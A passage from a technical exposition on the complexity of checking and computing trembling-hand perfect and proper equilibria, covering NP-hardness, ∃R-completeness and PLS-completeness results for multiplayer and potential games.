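- Σ_a p_a · u(a, b) ≥ u(c, b) for every column b
- p_a ≥ 0 for every action a, and Σ_a p_a = 1.

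The first constraint allows only mixtures that do at least as well as c in every column, and the objective adds up a mixture's advantages over c across the columns. Playing c itself meets the constraints and gives a total of 0, so the maximum is never negative. The maximum is positive exactly when some mixture weakly dominates c. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time.

In matching pennies with the option to decline, declining gives the row player −1 against Heads or Tails and 0 against Decline. A mixture with probabilities p_H, p_T and p_D gives p_H − p_T − p_D against Heads, which is 2p_H more than declining gives, because the probabilities add up to 1. The advantage is 2p_T against Tails and 0 against Decline. The program therefore maximises 2p_H + 2p_T, and any mixture that never declines achieves the optimum of 2. Because the optimum is positive, declining is weakly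 dominated.

The same program for Heads has an optimum of 0, because only playing Heads with probability 1 meets the constraints. Heads gives a payoff of 1 against Heads, and any mixture that puts weight on another strategy gives less.

To find all the pure perfect equilibria of a two-player game, we can run the linear program once for each action, cross out the dominated actions and check which of the remaining cells are Nash equilibria. A ten-by-ten table needs 20 linear programs and at most 100 checks. We can therefore test any pure profile of a two-player game in polynomial time, and also decide in polynomial time whether the game has a pure perfect equilibrium.

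The payoff table of a game tree may be far too large to write out. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has more than a million pure strategies. In *New Results on the Verification of Nash Refinements for Extensive–Form Games*, Gatti and Panozzo (2012) use a more compact description to show that checking whether a strategy profile is a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game takes polynomial time in the size of the tree. They knew of no result on checking extensive-form perfect equilibrium in two-player games.

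### Three players and the minmax value

With three players, the linear program needs one column for each combination of the other two players' actions, and it still detects weak dominance. But passing this test no longer guarantees that an equilibrium is perfect, because the players tremble independently.

Suppose players 2 and 3 each show heads or tails, and player 1 bets on one of three events: both show heads, player 2 shows tails, or player 3 shows tails. A correct bet pays 1. If players 2 and 3 show heads with probabilities x and y, the three bets have expected payoffs of xy, 1 − x and 1 − y.

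Player 1's minmax value is the lowest level to which the other two can hold player 1's best expected payoff by randomising independently. If they hold every bet to at most v, then x and y are both at least 1 − v, so xy is at least (1 − v)². Since xy is also at most v, v ≥ (1 − v)². The smallest such v is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, which they achieve by each showing heads with probability of about 0.618. If they could coordinate, they could hold every bet to ⅓ by choosing heads/heads, heads/tails and tails/heads with probability ⅓ each.

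Now suppose each player can also opt out. Player 1 gets r if anyone opts out, and players 2 and 3 always get 0. The profile in which everyone opts out is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can change their payoff by deviating alone. Players 2 and 3 are always indifferent, so the profile is perfect if some trembles make opting out a best reply for player 1.

Player 1's choice matters only if players 2 and 3 both slip and show a coin. Opting out is then a best reply exactly when no bet is worth more than r. So the profile is perfect exactly when there are numbers x and y, strictly between 0 and 1, with

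xy ≤ r, 1 − x ≤ r and 1 − y ≤ r.

If r is 0.4, x = y = 0.61 is a solution, so the profile is perfect. If r is 0.36, x and y must both be at least 0.64, which makes xy at least 0.4096, so there is no solution and the profile is not perfect. Opting out is still not weakly dominated at r = 0.36, because coordinated slips could hold every bet to about ⅓, so the linear program would not detect that the profile is not perfect.

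In a note first circulated in 2008, Miltersen uses the same construction but replaces the coins with an arbitrary three-player game. Christian Borgs and colleagues had just shown that it is NP-hard to tell whether player 1's minmax value in such a game is below or above a given number r. Miltersen reduces that problem to checking whether a given pure equilibrium is perfect.

If the minmax value is below r, players 2 and 3 have mixed strategies that hold every action of player 1 below r. Let each of them slip into their minmax strategy with probability 1/k, and into a uniform mixture of all actions with probability 1/k². The probability that both follow their minmax strategies is 1/k², and in that case player 1 loses a fixed amount by not having opted out. All the other ways in which both take part have a combined probability of order 1/k³, so for large k any gains from them are too small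 to offset this loss. Opting out is therefore a best reply, and the profile is perfect.

Suppose instead that the minmax value is above r. However the players tremble, players 2 and 3 play independent mixtures when both take part, and player 1 has an action that yields more than r against those mixtures. If either of them opts out, that action yields r, the same as opting out. Opting out is therefore never a best reply for player 1 to a fully mixed profile, so the equilibrium is not perfect.

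A polynomial-time test for perfection would thus also solve the minmax problem and every problem in NP in polynomial time. The minmax problem is hard because players 2 and 3 randomise independently. If they could coordinate, a linear program over their joint probabilities would find the minmax value. Since they can't, their probabilities multiply, and the value can be irrational even if every payoff is a whole number, as with the coins. *Approximability and parameterized complexity of minmax values* (2008) characterises when the value can be irrational in terms of the number of player 1's strategies and the number of distinct payoffs.

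### Real solutions to polynomial inequalities

With the coins, checking perfection meant deciding whether three polynomial inequalities have a solution in real numbers. The complexity class ∃R ("exists R") contains every problem that a polynomial-time procedure can translate into the question of whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys the class and lists the problems known to be complete for it, meaning those in ∃R into which every other problem in ∃R can be translated in this way.

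∃R contains all of NP, because the equation x(1 − x) = 0 restricts a real variable to 0 or 1, so it can represent a yes-or-no choice. ∃R may be larger than NP, since a real solution can be too long to serve as a certificate. For example, the equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on are short, but x₃₀ has more than 160 million digits. Every problem in ∃R can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but the known algorithms can take exponential time.

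Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Trembling Hand Perfection and Other Equilibrium Refinements*, gave the first sign that checking perfection might not be in NP. They proved that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers reaches a given whole number. Schaefer and colleagues list that problem among those not known to be in NP. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen also proved analogous results for proper, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria.

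Hansen then proved in *The Real Computational Complexity of Minmax Value and Equilibrium Refinements* (2017; journal version 2019) that checking whether an equilibrium is perfect is ∃R-complete for games with three or more players. This holds whether the game is given as a table or a tree, and even if the given equilibrium is pure.

The problem belongs to ∃R, even though the definition of perfection refers to infinitely many trembles. For a pure profile a and a fixed ε, polynomial inequalities can state that some fully mixed profile lies within ε of a and that each aᵢ is a best reply to it. Perfection requires such a profile for every positive ε. If a is not perfect, the fully mixed profiles to which each aᵢ is a best reply all stay at least some distance away from a. Theorems in real algebra give a positive lower bound on that distance, so it is enough to check a single ε below the bound.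 The bound is extremely small, but a short chain of repeated squarings can define it.

### Hardness when all players share one payoff

Players 2 and 3 are indifferent between all outcomes of Miltersen's game. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that checking whether a pure equilibrium is perfect remains NP-hard even if all three players always get the same payoff as each other, although finding a pure perfect equilibrium in such a game is easy.

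The reduction starts with a game in which two team members try to hold down the payoff of an adversary. Let v be the adversary's minmax value. Borgs and colleagues showed that, for a given threshold r, it is NP-hard to tell whether v ≤ r − δ or v ≥ r + δ, even when one of them is guaranteed to be true. If each player has m actions, the margin δ is of order 1/m².

The new game gives each player the option to opt out. Everyone then gets

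- the adversary's payoff in the original game, if nobody opts out
- r − δ/2, if exactly one team member opts out
- r, in every other case.

We check the profile in which all three opt out. A team member who deviates alone lowers the shared payoff from r to r − δ/2, so both team members strictly prefer to opt out, and small trembles do not change that. Without the penalty, a team member might gain by taking part whenever the other two trembled, since the team now shares the adversary's payoff.

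The adversary's choice affects the payoff only if both team members take part. Suppose v ≤ r − δ and that when the team members tremble, they mostly play their minmax strategies. When both take part, each of the adversary's original actions then gives at most about r − δ, while opting out gives r. Opting out is therefore a best reply, so the profile is perfect.

If v ≥ r + δ, the adversary has an action worth at least r + δ against any independent slips in which both team members take part. That action does as well as opting out in all other cases, so opting out is not a best reply and the profile is not perfect.

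In the first case, the team members slip into strategies that lower their own payoff. Selten's definition allows this because a tremble does not have to benefit anyone.

The paper's rule differs slightly in that it gives r − δ/2 only if the adversary also opts out, which makes the first half of the proof fail. In the coin game, v is about 0.382. Suppose r = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and each team member has a 1 per cent chance of slipping. Under the paper's rule, an adversary that opts out loses 0.05 whenever exactly one team member slips, or about 0.001 on average, and gains only about 0.00001 on average from the cases in which both slip. The paper's estimate treats the two slips as if they always coincided. Applying the penalty whatever the adversary does, as in the rules above, removes this loss and makes both halves of the proof work.

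### What a certificate would look like

Miltersen did not know whether checking perfection is in NP, that is, whether every perfect equilibrium has a short certificate. A ranked list of beliefs, as in the work of Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, is a natural candidate because it replaces an infinite sequence of trembles with a finite list. But *A finite characterization of perfect equilibria* (Callejas, Govindan and Pahl, 2021) points out that Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's characterisation includes an independence condition that cannot be verified in finitely many steps.

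Srihari Govindan and Tilman Klumpp avoided this condition in 2003 by giving each player a ranked list of mixed strategies. Level 0 is the player's equilibrium strategy, and every action must have positive probability at some level. The lists determine what each player believes about the others. At level k, a player considers every combination in which the other players' levels add up to k, so a level-1 mistake by one opponent counts at level 1, and level-1 mistakes by two opponents count at level 2. A profile is perfect exactly when some such lists, with finitely many levels, make each equilibrium strategy optimal when later levels only break ties left by earlier ones.

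In the coin game with r = 0.4, players 2 and 3 can each have a level-1 strategy that shows heads with probability 0.61. At levels 0 and 1, at least one of them opts out, so player 1 gets r from every action. Level 2 is the first level at which both show a coin, and there player 1 does better by opting out than by making any bet.

For two players, one level beyond the equilibrium is always enough. For three or more, Govindan and Klumpp proved that some finite number of levels is enough but did not calculate how many. Callejas and colleagues calculated a bound, and their rough general formula gives about 10⁷⁵ levels for three players with two actions each. They believe the bound can be improved, so actual certificates may be much shorter.

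Even a list with few levels may need irrational probabilities. Set r at ½ and replace the three bets on the coins with four actions worth

- xy
- 1 − xy
- ½ + ½(x − y)
- ½ + ½(y − x).

These are all at most ½ only if xy = ½ and x = y, so both probabilities must be exactly 1/√2. The profile in which everyone opts out is perfect, but we cannot prove this with a list of rational numbers. A certificate could describe 1/√2 as the positive solution of 2x² = 1, but such descriptions might become very long in larger games.

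Hansen's theorem suggests that no other kind of certificate will do much better. Because the problem is ∃R-complete, short certificates for all perfect equilibria would place all of ∃R in NP. Schaefer and colleagues note that researchers usually consider this unlikely, though nobody has ruled it out.

Sequential equilibrium is a weaker concept, and beliefs do make a good certificate for it. Gatti and Panozzo give an algorithm that checks a sequential equilibrium in polynomial time, for any number of players, if the input includes the players' beliefs at each information set. Hansen showed that the problem is ∃R-complete with three or more players if the input contains only the strategies.

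### Does hardness count against the concept?

Miltersen suggests that the hardness is arguably "a deficiency of the trembling hand solution concept". The argument is that an equilibrium is supposed to be a recommendation players have reason to follow, and if they cannot tell whether a profile is perfect, its perfection cannot persuade them to follow it. Gatti and Panozzo similarly argue that relying on a software agent seems impractical if users cannot verify that its strategy is optimal, and that users may have to settle for approximate concepts.

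Anagnostides and colleagues come closest to a reply when they argue that a search problem should not count as hard just because its solutions are hard to verify. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Similarly, an analyst who derives an equilibrium from particular trembles knows that it is perfect and can show the trembles to others. This is a good answer for someone who solves the game, but it does not help a player who receives a recommended equilibrium without the trembles used to derive it.

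The hardness also depends on the freedom to choose trembles. Suppose everyone expects each unintended action to have the same probability ε. In a three-player table, the expected payoff of each action is a polynomial in ε of degree at most 2. For small ε, we can compare two actions by their constant terms, breaking ties with the coefficients of ε and then those of ε². A player with a definite view of how the others slip can therefore check a recommendation easily. It is hard to decide whether *any* trembles would support it. So the hardness results add to Kim's complaint that Selten's definition leaves the trembles too free, but they do not show that players would find it hard to act on a particular theory of mistakes.

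Checking is hard only for equilibria with ties, since strict ones are always perfect.

Proper equilibria are harder to check than perfect equilibria. Miltersen did not know how hard the check is with two players. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is NP-hard. Symbolic strategies, which give each probability as an expression in ε, avoid this difficulty because they include the trembles.

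### Whether a three-player game has any pure perfect equilibrium

All these theorems concern a given equilibrium. Deciding whether a three-player game has a pure perfect equilibrium is a separate problem that they do not settle, but a small change to Miltersen's game shows that it is NP-hard. The 22 game-theory entries in Schaefer and colleagues' compendium do not include this problem.

Player 1's payoffs stay the same. If player 1 opts out, players 2 and 3 each get 1 for opting out and 0 for anything else. Each player's actions, including opting out, are numbered from 1 upwards. If player 1 takes part, players 2 and 3 play a form of matching pennies with the numbers of their chosen actions. Player 2 gets 1 if the two numbers have an even sum, player 3 gets 1 if the sum is odd, and the other gets 0.

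When player 1 takes part, the loser can always win by switching between an odd and an even action, so no pure Nash equilibrium has player 1 taking part. When player 1 opts out, players 2 and 3 strictly prefer to opt out too, so the only pure Nash equilibrium is for everyone to opt out. Small trembles do not change the choices of players 2 and 3, and player 1 faces the same decision as in Miltersen's game. The new game therefore has a pure perfect equilibrium if the minmax value is below r, but not if it is above r.

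The problem is also in ∃R. A three-player game with m actions per player has only m³ pure profiles, and asking whether any of them is perfect combines m³ questions in ∃R into one. The reduction does not show that the problem is ∃R-complete, because it does not cover games whose minmax value is exactly r.

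## Finding a pure perfect equilibrium in potential games

Every finite potential game has a pure perfect equilibrium. A short calculation finds one when there are few players and a full payoff table. With many players, finding a pure perfect equilibrium is as hard as finding a pure Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows a fast general method for either, though fast methods exist for some congestion games.

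### A few players and a full payoff table

The existence proof for potential games averages the potential over small trembles and takes a maximum. Anagnostides and colleagues turn this into an algorithm by giving every unintended action the same probability ε. The expected potential of each profile of intended actions is then a polynomial in ε, and the algorithm picks the profile whose polynomial is largest when ε is small. It does this by comparing constant terms first, then breaking ties with the coefficients of ε, ε² and so on.

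In their example, both players always get the same payoff, so this payoff is the potential.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 |

Three cells have the maximum payoff of 1, and all three are Nash equilibria. The players get 0 only at Bottom/Right, so the expected potential is 1 minus the probability of that cell:

- Top/Left: 1 − ε²
- Top/Right and Bottom/Left: 1 − ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε + ε²
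- Bottom/Right: 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε².

Top/Left has the largest polynomial, because both players must make a mistake to get from there to 0. It is also the game's only perfect equilibrium, since Top weakly dominates Bottom and Left weakly dominates Right.

With three players and ten actions each, there are 1,000 polynomials of degree at most 3. For any fixed number of players, the calculation takes polynomial time in the size of the table. When the players always receive the same payoff as each other, the equilibrium it finds also gives them the highest payoff in the table.

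Yet it is NP-hard to check whether a given pure profile is perfect, even when three players share one payoff function. The algorithm avoids this difficulty because it chooses the trembles, whereas checking a given profile requires considering all possible trembles. The following common-payoff game shows the difference.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

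With equal trembles, the expected potential is 3 − 5ε + ε² at Top/Left and 3 − 4ε − ε² at Bottom/Left, so the algorithm returns Bottom/Left. But Top/Left is also perfect, because Top is the better row whenever the column player is more than twice as likely to tremble to Centre as to Right. A checker has to find such trembles to confirm that Top/Left is perfect, which the algorithm never needs to do.

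### Many players and local search

A payoff table for 50 players with two actions each has about 56 quadrillion entries, but many large games have short descriptions. A congestion game, for instance, can be described by listing the resources, their delays and the sets of resources each player may choose. Anagnostides and colleagues call a potential game concise if its potential is given as a list of additions and multiplications, where the two factors of each multiplication depend on different players' strategies. This restriction rules out repeated squaring, which could produce numbers too long to write down.

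Trying all 2⁵⁰ profiles of such a game is not practical. Instead, one can start from any profile and let one player at a time switch to a better action. Each switch raises the potential, so the process ends at a pure Nash equilibrium, but it may take a very long time.

Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988), in *How Easy Is Local Search?*, defined a class for problems of this kind, called PLS, for polynomial local search. A problem in PLS has a finite set of candidate solutions, some of which are neighbours of each other. There must be polynomial-time procedures that

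- produce a first candidate
- compute any candidate's value
- find a neighbour with a better value, or report that there is none.

The task is to find a local optimum, a candidate with no better neighbour. One always exists because the set of candidates is finite, so values cannot improve forever. An algorithm may return any local optimum, so it can take a shortcut instead of moving repeatedly from a candidate to a better neighbour.

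A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every other problem in PLS can be translated into it, and its solutions translated back, in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PLS-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PLS, but nobody has found one. Still, PLS-complete problems are probably easier than NP-hard ones. Johnson and colleagues showed that no problem in PLS is NP-hard unless NP equals coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most researchers doubt that the two classes are equal.

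### Symbolic best replies

Anagnostides and colleagues find a pure perfect equilibrium by running the same kind of search with ε left as a symbol:

1. Choose any pure profile of intentions. A player with m actions plays the intended one with probability 1 − (m − 1)ε and each of the others with probability ε.
2. Take one player and write the expected payoff of each of that player's actions as a polynomial in ε.
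3. If another action has a larger polynomial than the intended one for small ε, make the best such action the new intention.
4. Continue with the other players, and stop when nobody can improve.

In the two-by-two game above, suppose the players start by intending to play Bottom/Right. The row player expects 1 from Top and ε from Bottom, and switches to Top. The column player now expects 1 from Left and 1 − ε from Right. The constant terms are equal, but Right has the lower coefficient of ε, so the column player switches to Left. At Top/Left, the row player expects 1 from Top and 1 − ε from Bottom, so the search stops. A search using ordinary best replies would have stopped one step earlier, at Top/Right, where both players already get 1.

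Along this path, the expected potential rises from 2ε − ε² to 1 − ε + ε² and then to 1 − ε². It rises at every step in any potential game, because it changes by exactly as much as the moving player's expected payoff. So no profile can come up twice, and the search must stop. At the final profile, no player can gain by switching strategies when ε is small enough, so the profile is an equilibrium of perturbed games with arbitrarily small trembles and is therefore perfect.

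The polynomials are easy to compute because, with n players, each has degree at most n and is determined by n + 1 values. We can carry out the listed additions and multiplications with ε set to 0, 1, 2, …, n and then recover the coefficients. Most of these values of ε make no sense as probabilities, but the algebra is the same.

To show that the problem is in PLS, Anagnostides and colleagues also need to express each polynomial as a whole number, so that larger polynomials get larger numbers. They do this by writing the coefficients next to each other like digits. For the three polynomials on the path above, we can add 5 to each coefficient to avoid negative numbers. Then (0, 2, −1) becomes 574, (1, −1, 1) becomes 646, and (1, 0, −1) becomes 654. In general, the coefficients need rescaling and each takes much more space than one digit, but the numbers still have polynomial length.

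This result depends on how we define PLS. Many authors also require a fast way to check any proposed solution, and there is no fast way to check whether a profile is a perfect equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues use the definition of Johnson and colleagues, which does not have this requirement. Every profile where the symbolic search stops is perfect, but some perfect equilibria, such as Top/Left in the game with three columns, are not stopping points.

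### Where the hardness comes from

Finding a pure perfect equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a pure Nash equilibrium, because every pure perfect equilibrium is also a pure Nash equilibrium. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (2004) that finding a pure Nash equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be PLS-complete. Each variable takes the value "yes" or "no". Each clause names three variables and adds a penalty w if all three have the same value. The task is to find an assignment where changing any single variable does not lower the total penalty.

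In the corresponding congestion game, the players are the variables, and each clause has a "yes" resource and a "no" resource. A player who chooses "yes" uses the "yes" resource of every clause that contains their variable, and a player who chooses "no" uses the "no" resource of each of those clauses. A resource causes no delay with one or two users and a delay of w with three. A player who switches therefore changes their own delay by exactly the change in the total penalty, so the pure Nash equilibria are the solutions of the puzzle.

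This, together with the symbolic search, makes finding a pure perfect equilibrium in a concise potential game PLS-complete. Requiring a pure Nash equilibrium to also be perfect therefore adds at most a polynomial amount of work.

Finding a pure Nash equilibrium is also PLS-complete in games on a network where each pair of linked players shares a payoff, so hardness does not require clauses of three variables. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) cites a 2011 proof of this by Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis.

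### Proper equilibria

For proper equilibria, each player chooses a ranking of actions instead of a single action, and plays the ranked actions with probabilities proportional to 1, ε, ε² and so on, as in Kohlberg and Mertens's construction. A player with ten actions has more than 3.6 million rankings, but can find the best reply by sorting the actions by expected payoff, from highest to lowest.

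Myerson's three-by-three game, in which Middle/Centre is perfect but not proper, shows what this changes. With equal trembles, a search that starts at Middle/Centre stops there. Now suppose the column player ranks Centre first, Left second and Right third. Up to a common factor, the row player expects

- from Top: ε − 9ε²
- from Middle: −7ε²
- from Bottom: −7 − 9ε − 7ε².

The row player therefore ranks Top first, then Middle, then Bottom. The column player responds by ranking Left first. The search ends at Top/Left, which is the proper equilibrium.

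The expected potential rises at every step here too. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that every finite potential game has a pure proper equilibrium, and that finding one in a concise potential game is PLS-complete. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean had earlier proved only that a pure perfect equilibrium exists.

### Game trees

In a game of perfect information, one backward pass through the tree finds a pure perfect equilibrium. When some moves are hidden, a backward pass can still find one player's best reply to the others' current strategies. If the game has a potential, repeating this for one player after another leads to an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues use this method to show that finding a pure extensive-form perfect equilibrium and finding a pure quasi-perfect equilibrium are both PLS-complete in potential games. The two problems differ only in which trembles a player allows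 for during the pass.

Proper equilibria of the table of complete plans are harder to find, because a player would have to rank exponentially many plans. Zhang and colleagues show that a much faster alternative to ranking them all is unlikely to exist. The probability that the ranking assigns to an action depends on how many plans rank above the best plan that includes the action. Finding that number can be as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit.

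They therefore rank actions instead of plans. For each action at each decision point, they compute the highest payoff the player can get from any plan that includes it. If this payoff is lower for one action than for another, the player's plan must include the first action with at most ε times the probability of the second. For example, suppose a player faces 20 separate yes-or-no choices, and each "yes" lowers the payoff by a different amount. It is enough to sort the 20 amounts and say "yes" with probability ε to the choice with the smallest, ε² to the next, and so on. Zhang and colleagues prove that as ε goes to zero, this method gives exactly the proper equilibria of the table of plans. Finding a proper equilibrium in a game tree with a potential is therefore in PLS.

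In a polytope game, a player's pure strategies are the corners of a region defined by linear inequalities. The region may have exponentially many corners, as with the routes through a network. Finding a perfect equilibrium of a concise polytope game with a potential is still in PLS, because players' slips can be directed towards a single chosen point inside the region, and the search then needs only ordinary best replies. But finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard, even if there are two players with the same payoff and the second has only two actions.

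The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Zhang and colleagues design the payoffs so that player 1 loses least by mistakenly choosing an equal split, if one exists, and next least by mistakenly opting out. In a proper equilibrium, a mistake that loses less must be far more likely, and player 2's best action depends on whether player 1's most likely mistake is an equal split or opting out. Player 2's equilibrium choice therefore shows whether the list has an equal split.

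Two-player zero-sum games are easier. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for those represented as game trees. ChatGPT played a substantial role in developing the paper's main theorem.

### Drivers with the same start and destination

In a symmetric network congestion game, all drivers travel between the same two points and can use the same routes. Fabrikant and colleagues showed how to find a pure Nash equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time. With n drivers, they replace each road with n parallel lanes that each hold one driver. The lanes have delays d(1), d(2), …, d(n), where d(k) is the road's delay with k users. Delays never fall as traffic grows, so a flow of n drivers with the least total lane delay can fill each road's lanes in order. That total then equals Rosenthal's potential,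 and a flow that minimizes it is an equilibrium. Finding this flow is a minimum-cost flow problem, for which fast algorithms have existed for decades.

To find a perfect equilibrium, Anagnostides and colleagues first include the trembles in the delays. Suppose there are B routes, b of them use a certain road, and each unintended route has probability ε. A driver who intends a route along this road ends up on the road with probability 1 − (B − b)ε, and any other driver does with probability bε. Let D(k) be the average delay for a driver on the road when k drivers, including this one, intend to use it. If we replace each d(k) with D(k), the minimum-cost flow gives a pure perfect equilibrium.

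In the earlier game with three drivers and two identical roads, the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. The lanes of each road originally have costs 1, 2 and 3, which become 1 + 2ε, 2 and 3 − 2ε with trembles. The minimum-cost flow uses the first lane of both roads and the second lane of one, so two drivers share a road and one drives alone.

In their proof, Anagnostides and colleagues define D(k) slightly differently, as an average that includes cases in which the driver has slipped off the road, and this can lead to the wrong equilibrium. Suppose two drivers choose between road A, with a delay of 2 for one driver and 3 for two, and road B, where the delay is always 2. A is weakly dominated, so both drivers should take B. But the paper's formula gives an average delay of 2 − ε + ε² on A when one driver intends to take it, and 2 − 2ε² on B when both intend to take it. A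 therefore appears faster, and the method assigns one driver to A. If we instead count the driver as certainly on the road, the delay is 2 + ε on A and 2 on B, so both drivers take B. The theorem holds with this correction.

The method works because all drivers have the same routes, so D(k) depends only on how many drivers intend to use a road. Suppose instead that three of driver 2's routes use a road but only one of driver 3's does. If driver 1 shares the road with driver 2, driver 3 slips onto it with probability ε, but if driver 1 shares it with driver 3, driver 2 slips onto it with probability 3ε. The average delay then depends on who the other driver is, so the game with trembles is no longer a congestion game on the same roads.

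It still has a potential, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved that every finite potential game is equivalent to some congestion game (a theorem restated in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, 2026). But the equivalent game may need many new resources that do not form a network, so the flow algorithm does not apply.

Symmetry alone does not make the problem easy. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure Nash equilibrium is PLS-complete both in networks where drivers have different endpoints and in symmetric congestion games that are not based on a network. For the second result, they take an asymmetric game and let every player choose from everyone's strategies. For each original player, they add a new resource to all of that player's strategies, with no delay for one user and an extremely long delay for two. In equilibrium,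 exactly one player plays each original player's role, so the symmetric game is as hard as the asymmetric one.

### Choosing servers or spanning trees

Symmetric matroid congestion games are the other class with a polynomial-time result. In a matroid, the sets of resources a player may choose all have the same size, and the player can get from any one to any other by swapping one resource at a time, with every set along the way also permitted. For example, each player might choose any three of 20 servers, or a set of links that connects all the towns in a region without forming a loop.

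Heiner Ackermann, Heiko Röglin and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2008 that ordinary best replies reach a pure Nash equilibrium quickly in these games. Suppose n players each choose k of R resources. There are at most nR different delays, one for each resource and number of users. If we number the delays from shortest to longest and compute Rosenthal's potential with these numbers in place of the delays, the result is at most n²Rk, because it sums nk numbers that are each at most nR. A player can reach a best reply through swaps that never bring in a slower resource and at least once bring in a faster one. Each best reply therefore lowers the sum by at least 1, so the search takes at most n²Rk moves. Ten players who each choose three of 20 servers need at most 6,000 moves.

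This argument depends only on how the delays are ranked, not on their sizes, so it also works when the delays are polynomials in ε. So if all players have the same permitted sets, symbolic best replies reach a pure perfect equilibrium within the same number of moves.

Both polynomial-time results for perfect equilibria assume that we know how many routes or permitted sets use each resource. These numbers are easy to compute for networks without directed cycles and for games like the one with 20 servers, but counting routes in an arbitrary network is hard. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to matroid games in which players have different permitted sets, and whether they hold for proper equilibria.

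They also describe a more general way to adapt algorithms to trembles. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many numbers the input contains, not on how long they are. Such an algorithm can usually run with polynomials in ε in place of numbers, as long as the expressions it produces do not become too complicated. Binary search cannot be adapted this way, because its number of steps depends on the required precision.

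### How costly a perfect equilibrium can be

Perfection can rule out very bad equilibria. In Nash's example of instability, it removes an equilibrium with zero payoffs. It is much less effective at ruling out bad equilibria in congestion games.

Suppose each resource's delay is a polynomial of degree at most d in the number of users, with no negative coefficients. Dario Paccagnan and Martin Gairing proved that it is NP-hard to estimate the lowest possible total delay to within a factor smaller than a constant that is 2 for d = 1, 5 for d = 2 and 15 for d = 3. If the total delay in every pure perfect equilibrium were within a factor of the minimum smaller than this constant, finding one such equilibrium would give an estimate that good, and a problem in PLS would therefore be NP-hard.

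Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that, unless NP equals coNP, there are games with linear delays in which a pure perfect equilibrium has a total delay arbitrarily close to twice the minimum, or higher. The same holds for pure proper equilibria. Their argument does not construct such a game.

### When one search is much longer than the other

Finding a pure perfect equilibrium is in general as hard as finding a pure Nash equilibrium, but it can take exponentially more steps in some games and exponentially fewer in others. Anagnostides and colleagues prove both gaps using a problem called MaxCut.

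A MaxCut problem consists of points joined by links with whole-number weights. We divide the points into two groups and try to maximise the total weight of the links between them. A local search moves one point at a time to the other group whenever that increases the total. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a local optimum is PLS-complete, and that for some sets of points and some starting divisions, every sequence of improving moves to a local optimum is exponentially long. If each point is a player who chooses a group, and every player's payoff is the total weight between the groups, then making ordinary best replies is the same as this local search.

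To make the symbolic search slow and the ordinary one fast, Anagnostides and colleagues replace each point with three players, who decide its side by majority vote. If two or more trios are split, every player's payoff falls by a small amount for each split trio.

A search using ordinary best replies soon ends. While several trios are split, their members can reduce the penalty by agreeing. In a unanimous trio, no single vote changes the majority, so no member has a reason to switch, even if the point is on the wrong side. If the members of each trio move one after another, the search ends after at most as many moves as there are players.

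With trembles, a vote in a unanimous trio can matter. Suppose there are ten points, all trios are unanimous, and moving a certain point would increase the total weight by Δ. If one member of its trio switches, the point moves whenever either of the other two slips, which adds 2Δε to the expected payoff. But the switch also splits the trio, so a slip by any of the 27 players in other trios creates a second split trio and triggers a penalty. In this case the paper's penalty is 1/60 for each of the two split trios, so the expected loss is 27 × 2/60 × ε = 0.9ε. Weights are whole numbers, so Δ is at least 1 for an improving move, and the gain exceeds the loss. If the move is not an improvement, switching only brings a loss.

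After the first member switches, a second can move the point immediately by switching too. The third then switches to guard against slips. The symbolic search therefore takes three steps for each step of the MaxCut search and can be exponentially long.

For the opposite result, Anagnostides and colleagues return to one player per point and add two players who each choose "default" or "escape". If both choose "escape", everyone gets a payoff larger than any MaxCut total, plus 1 for each point on the left. Otherwise, everyone gets the MaxCut total. If both extra players start at "default", neither can gain by switching alone, so ordinary best replies follow the MaxCut search and can take exponentially long. With trembles, each extra player might choose "escape" by mistake, which gives the other a reason to choose it. If the extra players move first, both soon choose "escape", all the other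 players move to the left, and the search ends after at most one move per player.

In each pair, the slow search is slow in any order of moves, but the speed of the fast search depends on the order. In the game with trios, for example, ordinary best replies can also take exponentially long if every trio starts out split. One member of the majority can then move a point alone, and an unlucky order of moves can keep the trios split while the players follow the MaxCut search.

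Every player in these games has two actions, which makes perfect and proper equilibria coincide, so the results also hold for proper equilibria. The game with trios also shows that deciding whether the symbolic search will finish within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

In the game with the two extra players, the symbolic search is useful even for finding just a Nash equilibrium. It finds one within a few rounds of moves, while the ordinary search may take exponentially long.

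## Computing a perfect equilibrium when players must randomise

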